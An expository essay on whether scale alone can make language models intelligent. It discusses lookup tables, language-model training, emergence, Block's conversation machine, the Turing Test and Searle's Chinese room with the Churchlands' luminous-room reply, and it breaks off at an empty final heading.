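# Lookup-table thought experiments and whether scale alone can produce intelligence

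## What a lookup table is and why it matters to the argument about scale

A lookup table is a store of ready-made answers, one for each input its maker anticipated. Multiplication tables and printed tables of logarithms are examples. Philosophers have imagined a much larger table that holds a sensible reply to every possible conversation. A machine that used it would talk like a person, yet most people who consider the case deny that the machine would think. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981. In the 2020s, critics of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, argued that these programs are in effect enormous lookup tables, and that making them larger can improve only the appearance of ability.

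### Two ways to multiply

A pure lookup table has no answer for an input that nobody entered. The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this limit with the multiplication table up to 12 × 12, which has 144 entries. A child can find 7 × 8 by reading off 56 in the seventh row and eighth column, but the table has no row for 13 × 12. A child who knows no products but can add could solve both problems more slowly, by starting at zero and adding the second number as many times as the first number requires. The same steps give 56 for 7 × 8 and 156 for 13 × 12.

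A bigger table would cover 13 × 12. All pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 need 10,000 entries, all pairs from 0 to 999 need a million, and each further digit multiplies the count by 100. The instruction for repeated addition stays the same length however large the numbers are, but it takes longer and longer to carry out, which is why people prefer long multiplication. In long multiplication, the child looks up the products of single digits and combines them by a rule. Such mixtures of lookup and rule are common. Yetman points out that stored answers are central to how digital computers and human brains work, so finding some retrieval inside a system reveals little about how the rest of it works.

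Mathematicians call the pairing of inputs with outputs a function. For numbers from 1 to 12, the table and repeated addition compute the same function by different methods, and someone who sees only the answers, and not how long they take, cannot tell which method produced them. A correct answer to 13 × 12 would rule out this table but not a larger one. Any function with a finite number of inputs could in principle be stored in a table, whatever process computes it now.

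Yetman's own example is Maha, a driver whose partner asks her to collect the children from school on the way home, by a route she has never driven. She arrives home with the children. She may have used a mental map of the neighbourhood, but she may also have tried every street until she found the school, or followed a habit, such as taking every right turn, that happened to lead there. Failure would be just as hard to interpret, since a driver with a perfect map can still meet a closed road.

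Retrieval can also be inexact, which blurs the line between the two methods. Suppose a translation program stores *chaton* as the French for "kitten" and indexes it by the pairs of adjacent letters in the English word. "Kitty" is not in the store, but three of its four letter pairs (ki, it, tt) match those of "kitten", so the program correctly returns *chaton*. Some critics think language models work by approximate retrieval of this kind. Yetman replies that a program that compares new inputs with stored features of old ones already does more than a table. That seems correct by the definition of a lookup table, though such a program is still far from knowing French.

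### What training puts into a language model

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes language models as deep neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The network turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

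The numbers by which the network multiplies are its parameters. Large models have billions or trillions of them, and no programmer chooses their values. They start out random, and training sets them:

1. The training program takes a passage of real text and has the network predict the next token.
2. It looks up the probability p that the network gave to the token that really came next, and computes a penalty, −log p. The penalty is zero if p was 1 and grows as p shrinks.
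3. It works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or slightly lower value would have reduced the penalty, and shifts each one a little in that direction.

The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually add a later stage, which Yann LeCun describes in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). In this stage, people rate the model's outputs, or a computer checks them if they are programs or proofs, and training adjusts the parameters to favour the good ones. "Scale" covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training, which tend to grow together.

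The penalty depends only on the function. It is lower when the network gives the right token a higher probability, however the network arrives at that probability. One way to lower it is memorization, which means storing particular training examples so that the model can reproduce them. Another is to learn a regularity that holds across many examples, which may lead to generalization, meaning correct answers to inputs that were not in the training data.

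Generalization comes in degrees. In the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls experiments from 1998 in which he trained small networks to output the same binary number they were given. The networks handled most new numbers of the kind they had seen, but they failed when the last digit took a value it had never had in training, even though "return the input" is about as simple as a rule can be. Marcus compares the training examples to a cloud of points. The networks performed reasonably well inside the cloud and broke down outside it, and he thinks the same is true of today's models. Krakauer and colleagues accordingly reserve "generalization" for success on tasks that are qualitatively different from anything in training, so a model can generalize in the ordinary sense without meeting their standard.

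Compressing data means using its regularities to describe it in fewer bits than a plain listing takes. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p: one bit if p was 1/2, ten bits if it was 1/1,024. The training penalty is the same quantity in different units, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it further. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin points out that training squeezes trillions of tokens into billions of parameters, which leaves no room to keep everything. In his account, a lossless store memorizes "like a lookup table", while a lossy one, like a JPEG photograph, has to discard detail, and what remains tends to place things with similar uses close together. A new sentence then falls near old ones that the model can already continue sensibly.

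Conklin's contrast is a little too neat. Lossless compression can amount to finding a rule. For example, repeated addition reproduces every entry of the multiplication table exactly, and the rule is much shorter than a table of a million entries. And lossy compression may produce only a blurred copy. A model lacks the room to keep all of its training text word for word, but that limit doesn't determine what it keeps instead.

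### The dismissal, and Anderson's reply in advance

The argument against scale, put as strongly as its defenders would want, has three premises:

1. A lookup table of any size only retrieves.
2. A language model is a large store of text patterns.
3. Adding to a store gives it more to retrieve and leaves its way of working unchanged.

It follows that a larger language model retrieves more and never comes to understand anything.

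Versions of this idea are common. The journalist Alex Reisner writes in The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026) that a language model is "essentially a huge database of contexts" together with the tokens most likely to follow them. He was responding to a study in which researchers extracted long passages of published books from commercial models. He concludes that AI "stores information and accesses it", that the industry's talk of learning is a shaky metaphor, and that forecasts of boundless improvement rest on that metaphor. In the World Science Festival conversation, the physicist Brian Greene asked Marcus whether ChatGPT's abilities had surprised him. Marcus answered that it was always obvious that "if you had a richer database, you'd do better". He compared the progress to moving from tables of word pairs to tables of seven-word strings and then hundred-word strings, and said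 that such progress was never going to be enough for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability.

Reisner and Marcus hold slightly different views. Reisner's description is close to premise 2 as it stands. Marcus accepts that networks generalize near their training data. His doubt about scale is about how far they generalize, so he would still have it if networks turned out not to be tables at all. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is a similar case. He says in LeCun and Manyika that developers must train a language model for all the situations it may meet, and that there is always a long tail of questions they have missed. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he disputes that language models are the way to get there.

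Premise 1 is true by definition, but the word "patterns" in premise 2 is ambiguous. If it means stored sequences of words, premise 1 applies, but premise 2 is then a factual claim about the inside of a network that has to be checked. If it means regularities of any kind, premise 2 is almost certainly true, but the rule for multiplying is also a regularity, and a system that applies rules is not a lookup table. The dismissal depends on the first meaning but often seems plausible because of the second. Reisner's preferred term for what models do, lossy compression, is ambiguous in the same way, and the legal scholar Matthew Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, calls it technically accurate "but thoroughly misleading". Philosophers still argue over how much of a trained model's behaviour fits the first meaning.

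Premise 3 is clearly true of lookup tables, where adding an entry leaves the others unchanged. In a neural network, the same parameters help produce many answers, and a network with more parameters, trained on more text, might support a different method.

The classic statement that size can matter in this way comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from those laws, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Explaining a large system can require concepts that are not apparent from its parts. For example, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, for thirty years before they explained it.

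*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey, applies Anderson's idea to AI. Krakauer and colleagues object that this literature mostly uses "emergence" for sudden or surprising gains in test scores, which are disputed, and loses what Anderson meant. They take his "different" to mean a new, shorter description that works without the microscopic details, as when an engineer describes water by its pressure and flow and ignores the molecules. On this reading, a claim of emergence doesn't require a sudden jump, but it does require evidence from inside the network that such a simpler organization has formed and produces the network's behavior.

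Krakauer and colleagues also see a difference from physics that enthusiasts tend to overlook. Molecules are simple and nobody adjusts them one by one, whereas training adjusts every parameter in a network to fit a very rich body of human writing. In the extreme case, a model could match its data detail by detail without any simpler internal picture, which would make it very nearly a lookup table. They say nobody knows in advance which tasks a model will master by being larger ("more is more") and which require a change in its internal structure ("more is different").

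### Two questions for the table

A lookup-table argument may claim that the table lacks practical capability, intelligence, understanding or consciousness, and an argument that succeeds for one of these may fail for another. Practical capability is the ability to do a task. Calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic, but hardly anyone calls them intelligent. Intelligence usually means something broader. Krakauer and colleagues tie it to economy, or solving many problems with few ideas, and a gigantic table fails that standard however good its answers are. Understanding means grasping what words or problems are about, and consciousness means having experience. A table of conversations could draft a sound contract even if it understands nothing, and proving a hard theorem would not show that a model feels anything.

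Imagined lookup tables, and the real systems that resemble them, bear on two questions. The first is whether the table discredits behaviour as evidence of intelligence. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether an interrogator could tell a machine from a person by its typed answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates two claims about such tests: that passing would be good evidence of a mind, and that passing would logically guarantee one. A table that could pass without thinking threatens the second claim, even if the table is never built. It need not weaken the first, just as the possibility of smoke without fire doesn't make smoke a poor sign of fire. The question now arises for real systems. Rapaport (2026) observes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people who agree that language models have passed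 Turing's test still disagree about whether the models are intelligent.

Emergence through scale is the claim that enough parameters, data and computation can produce a difference in kind. A lookup table can grow without limit and still only retrieve entries. Whether this is evidence against emergence in a trained network depends on whether the network also keeps doing the same thing as it grows.

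## Block's conversation machine

Ned Block's machine is a counterexample to a definition of intelligence that philosophers and computer scientists drew from the Turing Test. How much it proves depends on what that definition claims.

### From a test to a definition

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described his test as an "imitation game" between an interrogator, a computer and a person. The person tries to help the interrogator, and the computer may do anything to mislead them. For example, if asked to multiply large numbers, it may pause for a long time and then give a plausible wrong answer. The interrogator may raise any subject, and in one of Turing's sample exchanges the machine defends the opening of a sonnet, objecting that "a spring day" would not scan in place of "a summer's day".

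Many readers took Turing's test as a definition of intelligence, on which to be intelligent is to pass the test. That reading is a form of behaviourism, the view that to have a mental state or ability is to behave, or be ready to behave, in certain ways. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, traces the table objection to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who raised it briefly in 1956. They observed that a machine could in principle store a response to every possible input and look each one up in a "dictionary". Such a machine would satisfy the definition without matching "our usual intuitive concept of thinking".

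Block stated the objection in full in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being smarter than other people. He improves the behaviorist definition of intelligence before attacking it, so that his machine is a counterexample to the best available version.

The crude version defines intelligence as passing the test, so nobody can ask whether a machine passed by luck or failed because of some irrelevant fault. Block therefore replaces passing with a disposition to pass. He then removes the human judge, because a simple program can fool one. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code by picking out key words. If someone typed "I know everybody laughed at me", it might ask "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could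 talk to it in private. A judge might also reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. So Block grants the behaviourist, for the sake of argument, that someone can say what makes a reply "sensible" without mentioning judges or intelligence, though he doubts that anyone can.

The last repair answers three standard objections to behaviourism. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued that what a desire leads someone to do depends on their other beliefs and desires. For example, someone who wants an ice cream won't take one he thinks is axle grease. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors, some of whom never show the pain they feel while others fake pain. Paralysed people can also be in pain without any of the usual behaviour.

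Block points out that, for intelligence, these objections show only that a thinker may not be disposed to act intelligently, because it is paralyzed or believes that doing so is against its interest. They do not show that something could respond intelligently to everything without being intelligent. Pain is easy to fake, but anything that could fake good conversation perfectly would seem to need intelligence to do it.

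To deal with the remaining problem, that a thinker can be intelligent without being disposed to answer sensibly, Block changes "disposition" to "capacity". A disposition is roughly a list of statements of the form "if this input arrives, this output follows". A capacity adds a condition on the system's internal state, so its statements take the form "if the system is in such a state and this input arrives, this output follows". The paralysed thinker would answer if her muscles worked, and the thinker who plays dumb would answer if he wanted to, so both have the capacity.

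Block calls the resulting definition the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. It defines intelligence (strictly, conversational intelligence) as the capacity to give sensible verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli, "whatever they may be". This includes everything an interrogator might have typed as well as what the interrogator did type, so the definition does not depend on anyone's skill at asking questions.

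### How the machine works

Block now describes something that meets this definition.

1. Take every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour or less. The number of these typable strings is enormous but finite, because a typist can produce only so many different sequences of letters in an hour.
2. Keep the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party, say the one who types every second sentence, always makes a reasonable contribution. These are the sensible strings. The other party may write anything at all. Even nonsense is a sensible reply to a request for nonsense.
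3. Record all the sensible strings on tape.
4. When the interrogator types a sentence A, search the tape for the strings that begin with A, pick one at random and type its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, search for the strings that begin with A, B and C, pick one of those and type its fourth sentence. Continue in this way until the hour is over.

Only the second step takes judgement, and people do it in advance. Block imagines a large, clever team with a very generous grant. To make the machine convincing, they would probably have to give it a definite personality and history. He suggests using the answers his Aunt Bertha might give at a teletype.

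McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, illustrates the search with a short exchange. The judge types "It's so sunny today". Many strings on the tape open with that sentence, and the machine happens to pick one that continues "Gee, the forecast was for rain." The judge types "Yes, I lied." The machine then keeps only the strings that contain all three sentences in that order and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, "I guess I pass the first part of the test!"

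The reply is a good joke, and it depends on the whole exchange. The machine found it by comparing letters, without any model of weather or lying. Because the machine matches the entire conversation so far, it would also be able to answer questions about earlier remarks. If the judge had asked what the forecast was, every string that fitted would have continued with a sensible answer, most likely "rain". The tape contains every sensible string, so the machine will always have a match until the hour is up.

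Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark. Below each reply is a branch for every remark the judge might type next, and the programmers write one reply on each branch. The machine follows the branches that match the judge's remarks. Because the tree needs only one reply to each remark, and conversations that begin alike share their opening branches, it is much smaller than the list of strings, but it is no more intelligent. McDermott notes that the judge's remarks now determine the whole conversation, so the two sentences "It's so sunny today" and "Yes, I lied" are enough to locate the joke. He adds that the programmers would also have to store timings, because a judge would notice if Aunt Bertha took no longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

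In either version, the machine, which philosophers later nicknamed Blockhead, is a lookup table in the strict sense. It finds the conversation so far in the table and returns the next sentence stored there. A two-hour test would need a larger table but the same search procedure.

Block's argument does not depend on typing either. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on a series of black and white dot pictures. Nobody would call them unintelligent for that reason. There are finitely many such pictures at a given resolution, so there are finitely many sequences of them in a given time. If the other senses work in a similar way, programmers could in principle list every possible course of experience and store a suitable action for each. A robot with that table would behave as intelligently as a person in every situation, and the argument would then apply to behaviourism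 about intelligence in general.

### The verdict and the reason for it

The machine is intelligent under the neo-Turing Test conception, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence on display is its programmers'. If it answers a remark with a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. He concludes that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. This second claim, psychologism, implies that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, while one is fully intelligent and the other not at all.

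Block compares the machine with a two-way radio. If an intelligent person is at the other end, sensible replies come out of the loudspeaker, but nobody credits the radio with intelligence. The machine also passes on other people's intelligence, in this case its programmers'. However, the radio cannot reply on its own, because the person at the other end has to hear each question before answering it. The machine's programmers finish their work before the conversation begins and never hear the interrogator. Unlike the radio, the machine therefore has the capacity that the definition requires, which makes it a counterexample.

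In Block's other comparison, a man named Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the reply onto the first board, and continues this way, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Jones looks like a genius until someone learns his method, which he took from a comic book. Georges Rey, the philosopher who told Block the story, said it was true.

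In a footnote, Block says that the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". It would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and its tapes. He therefore says it is not quite right to fault the machine for getting its answers from other people, as both comparisons suggest. The programmers' cleverness explains only why the machine seems intelligent.

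The footnote matters because the two explanations give different results in other cases. Someone who has learned chess by studying grandmasters' games relies heavily on their thinking, but when she works out a move in a new position, the move is her own. Relying on other minds counts against a performance only if the process that produces it merely passes on their answers, and one has to examine the process to know whether it does.

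### Has he changed the subject?

A critic may object that "intelligent" ordinarily means "able to do what intelligent beings do", and that Block has added his own condition about internal processes. Block replies that the ordinary concept already allows performances to mislead, as the case of Jones shows. He also borrows an argument from Putnam about words for natural kinds, that something can have all the familiar signs of a kind without belonging to it. Fool's gold, for example, looks like gold, and a chemist who denies that it is gold has not changed the word's meaning.

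Block uses his Martians to answer a possible objection, that psychologism is chauvinist because it makes human information processing the standard for everyone else. Suppose that people traded with Martians for years, read their journals and enjoyed their films, and then discovered that Martian minds work by quite different mechanisms. It would be absurd to conclude that the Martians had never been intelligent. Psychologism does not require that conclusion, since it rules out at least one way of producing behaviour but does not demand any single way. Block objects to the machine because its processing lacks the "richness" that intelligence needs, not because it differs from ours.

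Block cannot say what this richness is. He writes that it may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and adds, "I wish I could say more". His argument doesn't need a definition, just as anyone could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one to offer. That seems right for a counterexample, which needs only one clear case. But the argument gives no way to tell whether a system that does more than search a list and less than a person does has enough richness.

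Some philosophers do not accept that Block's machine lacks intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the machine at least processes information, though inefficiently, and that this, together with its behaviour, might justify ascribing some level of intelligence to it. McDermott argues that the table could be an optimized form of a program that thinks, but he concedes that most people who hear the argument agree with Block.

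Block considers what would follow if people turned out to be such machines themselves. He compares this to asking atheists what they would say if they turned out to be God. They could grant that God would then exist and still remain atheists. Similarly, if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, then finding string-searchers there would show that string-searchers are intelligent. Block can accept this conditional because he thinks human heads don't contain string-searchers. He expects his critics to find answers to his arguments easily, and he thinks it absurd that someone long ago recorded both his words and their answers and put them in the critics' brains. Experiments in cognitive psychology also count heavily against the idea.

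### Impossible size and fixed length

No one could build the table, since the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. A definition has to hold in every possible case. If "bachelor" means an unmarried man, no bachelor could be married, even in a world with different laws of nature. Likewise, if intelligence were by definition the capacity for sensible replies, an unintelligent thing with that capacity would be a contradiction. Block coherently describes such a thing, so the definition fails even if no one could build it.

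A defender could reply that the link between sensible replies and intelligence is a law of human psychology. Block answers that the laws of physics prevent the machine from being built, because they limit how much information fits into a given space. Human psychology might be exactly the same in a world where gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, or in one where matter could store far more information. The table could exist in that second world, so the supposed law would fail there even though human psychology was unchanged.

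Another difficulty is the one-hour limit. The programmers must know in advance how long the test will last, so a tester who chose the length at random might still be asking questions when the tape ran out. Block replies that people have limits too. Few could complete a test of ninety years, and nobody could complete one of five hundred. A definition of intelligence that required endless conversation would therefore exclude people, the only beings everyone agrees are intelligent.

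The best version of this complaint appeals to an idealization from linguistics, that people can understand sentences of any length if we ignore boredom, limited memory and death. By the same standard, people could converse forever, whereas the machine would still reach the end of its tape. Block agrees, but says that the critic has now conceded Block's point. Stating the idealization requires distinguishing the mechanisms for language from those for memory and motivation, and imagining some of them improved while the others stay the same. A behaviourist can't make that distinction, because it is a theory about what goes on inside a person.

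This exchange shows a real difference between the machine and a person, the same one that separates a multiplication table from repeated addition. But an hour's conversation would not reveal it if the table covered the full hour. Block also describes a variant that never runs out, because its programmers, who still can't hear the conversation, keep extending the strings and reuse tape the machine has already passed. If that is logically possible, then even the ability to continue forever doesn't guarantee intelligence.

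### Is the fault in what the machine says?

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), accepts that the machine is unintelligent but rejects Block's explanation. He argues that it is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, Block has not shown that inner processes matter to the concept of intelligence, and Ben-Yami thinks the example even supports a version of behaviourism. He sides with Wittgenstein, who held that as far as psychology is concerned there may be "chaos inside".

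Ben-Yami's reply succeeds only if the machine's use of words would differ from a person's in some way. Three possible differences are that the machine stops when its tape ends, cannot discuss this morning's news, and cannot describe the room it stands in. Block answers the second by saying that the programmers could simulate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. He answers the third with the robot version, whose table covers sights and sounds as well as sentences. Ben-Yami's reply is therefore most plausible for the machine that only types. If the robot's behaviour would match a person's in every situation, it is hard to see what behavioural fault would be left, although a critic may fairly doubt that a finite table could achieve such a match.

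### What Turing needed

Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot raise a different objection, arguing that Block's reasoning, even if sound, does not count against Turing. As McDermott quotes them, they argue that the table would matter only if Turing had meant to define thinking, because only a definition would require success in the game to imply thought "in all possible worlds". They find no sign that he claimed this for any world but the actual one, where nobody can store or search such a table.

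The textual evidence favours them. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* cites a 1952 BBC broadcast in which Turing said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking", and added that if forced to, he could probably say only that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head. According to Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper, the mathematician Max Newman remarked in the same broadcast that one could soon write a routine to analyse every possible game of chess, if one didn't mind waiting thousands of millions of years for it to finish. Turing answered that this question of time would involve "all the real technical difficulty". Copeland takes the answer as a hint of how Turing would have dealt with the lookup table.

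McDermott agrees that Turing offered no definition but says he does not see "what difference the possible worlds make". They affect what counts as a counterexample. If a hidden pump could give a corpse a pulse, then life can't be defined as having a pulse. But a doctor who treats a pulse as a sign of life has reason for doubt only if there is a real chance of encountering such a pump.

The view Block attacks is not quite Turing's, but it is a real one. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker, it would have as good a claim as a person to know the theory of meaning for its language, however different its mechanism. An imaginary machine is a fair way to challenge views of that kind.

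### Behaviour as a definition and behaviour as evidence

The philosopher James Moor reads Turing's test as a source of evidence for intelligence rather than a definition of it. For Moor, a machine's passing a rigorous test would be good evidence that it was intelligent, but we could withdraw that conclusion if we later found a lookup table inside. Proudfoot objects that Turing saw intelligence differently, as an "emotional concept" that depends partly on the observer. She also notes that Block's counterexample works only against readings on which passing the test logically guarantees intelligence.

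Block accepts that we normally find out whether a system is intelligent by assessing what it can do, but he denies that this settles the matter. Before anyone knew how Jones played, his results were a good reason to think him brilliant, since very few people hold their own against grandmasters by relaying moves. Learning his method removed that reason, but chess results are still good evidence in ordinary cases. Similarly, how strongly a sensible conversation supports a belief in intelligence depends on how likely it is that something like a table produced it, which cannot be inferred from the mere logical possibility of such a table.

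*Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) argues that behavioural tests can still be useful despite Block's conclusion, but concedes that some of them could not detect a lookup table. It describes a hypothetical robot with a table listing how a person called Val would respond to every sound. The robot could pass a false-belief task, which tests whether someone understands that another person may be mistaken, because the table would already contain the right answer.

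*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) remarks that the language model GPT-4 can seem to philosophers like a thought experiment come to life. Like Blockhead, GPT-4 converses fluently, but nobody wrote each of its replies beforehand, as programmers did for Blockhead. Block's verdict therefore does not apply to GPT-4 without evidence about how the model produces its answers.

Block did not mean his verdict to cover every machine. He considers the objection that his argument would rule out intelligence in any machine, because the intelligence of any program could be credited to its programmers. He replies that he relies on no such principle. If people ever make an intelligent machine, he expects them to do it by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even if the parents'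 efforts produced it. Turing had made a similar suggestion in 1950, proposing that one might program something like a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to program an adult's.

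## The Chinese room and two replies about size

Block faulted his machine for its poor processing and allowed that a machine with richer processing might think. A year earlier, the philosopher John Searle had argued that no program, however rich, would be enough for understanding. If he is right, making a language model larger will not make it understand anything. Some of his critics reply that people judge badly at scales they cannot imagine, and others that his conclusion depends on the kind of instruction book he has in mind.

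### What is in the book

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If someone asks whether he ate the hamburger, the right answer is no, although the story doesn't state this. Schank's program could give such answers because it held general information about what happens in restaurants.

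Searle used the name "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He tested the claim by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. He does not know that the batches contain background information, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he understands none of the Chinese, and Searle argues that a computer running the same program would not either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

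*Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990), a later version of the Chinese room written for Scientific American, includes a sample rule that tells the man to take a "squiggle-squiggle sign" from one basket and put it next to a "squoggle-squoggle sign" from another. The rule book is easy to picture as a phrase book, with a question on the left of each page and its answer on the right. The man would then be doing the same search as Block's machine.

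The room in Searle's 1980 text is equipped for more than looking up phrases. It contains a ledger of rules, "data banks" of symbols, and pencils and scratch paper "for doing calculations". Searle says he can have "any formal program you like". In one variant, the man opens and closes valves on water pipes connected in the same pattern as the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle leaves the rules unspecified because he thinks their details make no difference.

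Searle argues that a person could follow any formal principles without understanding. He also separates this argument from the kind that Block was about to publish. He writes that machines with the same inputs and outputs may work on different principles, but "that is not the point at all".

Picturing the Chinese room as a phrase book makes Searle's argument look easier than it is. Hardly anyone thinks that a man copying answers from a phrase book understands them. But Searle must reach the same conclusion about a program that keeps track of the conversation, draws inferences and perhaps simulates every neuron in a brain, and a reader who pictures a phrase book has not yet considered that case.

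### Memorizing the system

The most common objection, the Systems Reply, is that although the man understands no Chinese, he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the data and the paper, and the whole system does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and the data, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room to work outdoors. The system would then have no part outside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means.

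According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, several philosophers reply that there would now be two minds in one head. David Cole notes that the people outside might ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is, or what he had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle or express his memories and opinions, so if anyone understands the questions, it is someone else. Jack Copeland adds that parts of a person can do what the person cannot. For example, modules in the brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although the catcher could not solve them.

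Searle had already considered a Chinese-speaking subsystem in the man's head. He objects that it would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", while the English-speaking part of him knows about restaurants and hamburgers. He adds that the only reason to believe in such a subsystem is that it has the right inputs, outputs and program. He thinks a stomach might also understand by that standard, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

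Copeland's example shows that Searle cannot conclude that nothing in the man understands just because the man doesn't, but it does not show that a second mind is there. Both sides rely on a judgement about what sort of thing could understand, and people may judge this badly when they imagine a man with a ledger.

### The luminous room

By 1990 Searle had reduced his argument to three axioms and a conclusion. He calls the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them "syntax", and their meaning "semantics". In *Could a Machine Think?*, published in the same issue of Scientific American as Searle's article, the philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990) reply that the third axiom carries "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion, and that the room only makes the axiom tempting. They construct a parallel argument about light and imagine a critic using it against James Clerk Maxwell,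 the physicist who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

| | Chinese room | Luminous room |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Programs are purely a matter of syntax. | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Axiom 2 | Minds have semantics: thoughts are about things. | The essential property of light is luminance. |
| Axiom 3 | Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it. | Forces alone neither amount to luminance nor guarantee it. |
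| Conclusion | Programs alone neither amount to minds nor guarantee them. | Electricity and magnetism neither amount to light nor guarantee it. |

The critic supports the third axiom with an experiment. A man stands in a dark room and pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the magnet produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous, but it is pitch-black.

Maxwell's theory is still right. The magnet does produce waves, but it moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for anyone to see them. If it goes up and down once a second, each wave is 300,000 kilometres long, while a wave of visible light is less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. The critic would protest that speed doesn't matter, because the room already contains everything that Maxwell says light requires. Searle likewise insists that a slow thinker is still a thinker. Maxwell could truthfully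 answer that the room is full of light too weak to see, but people in the 1860s would have laughed at him.

The example shows that people can fail to detect something because they are looking at it on the wrong scale. The Churchlands recall that the philosopher George Berkeley could not make sense of the idea that sound is only waves in the air. Others could not imagine that lifeless matter, however organized, might be alive. So even if the room seems to contain no understanding, that is weak evidence that it contains none.

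But the example gives no reason to think the room understands, and the Churchlands agreed with Searle that it doesn't. They doubted that anyone would produce a mind by writing rules for symbols, because such programs had done badly at tasks the brain does quickly, such as recognizing objects. They had more hope for networks of simple units working in parallel, the broad family that includes today's language models.

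Searle replies that the two cases are not analogous. Physicists explain light by what electromagnetic radiation causes, but symbols as such can only cause the next step of the program. He also imagines deciding that the Chinese symbols stand for chess moves, while someone at the window takes them as predictions about the stock market. The same shuffling of symbols would fit every interpretation, so he concludes that it has no meaning of its own.

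A real computer is a physical object with causal powers. Searle accepts this but says it cannot help strong AI, which holds that the program matters and the material does not. *Fast Thinking* (Dennett, 1987) defends a third possibility, which Searle's choice between abstract symbols and particular materials leaves out. Programming a machine changes which of its states lead to which others, and this gives the machine new powers. The same laptop can play strong chess with one program and not with another. That power is physical, but a laptop made of different materials could have it too. This answers the claim that a running program has no relevant causal powers, but it leaves open whether any causal organization of this kind is enough for meaning. The Churchlands thought that only further research could settle that.

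Searle extended his argument to neural networks by imagining a gym full of English speakers, each doing the work of one part of the network. The Churchlands object that no single neuron understands English either. They also calculate that a gym with one person for each neuron and one child for each connection would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times Earth's population. If someone did build such a system and modelled it faithfully on a human brain, the Churchlands would assume by default that it could think.

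Searle concedes that new mental features might emerge from the physical size and complexity of such a system. But he says this would have "nothing to do with computation", because one man working step by step could carry out every computation that the crowd does. More parameters and more training would change the computation a language model performs, but on his view a larger computation cannot bring understanding.

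### Billions of pages and millions of years

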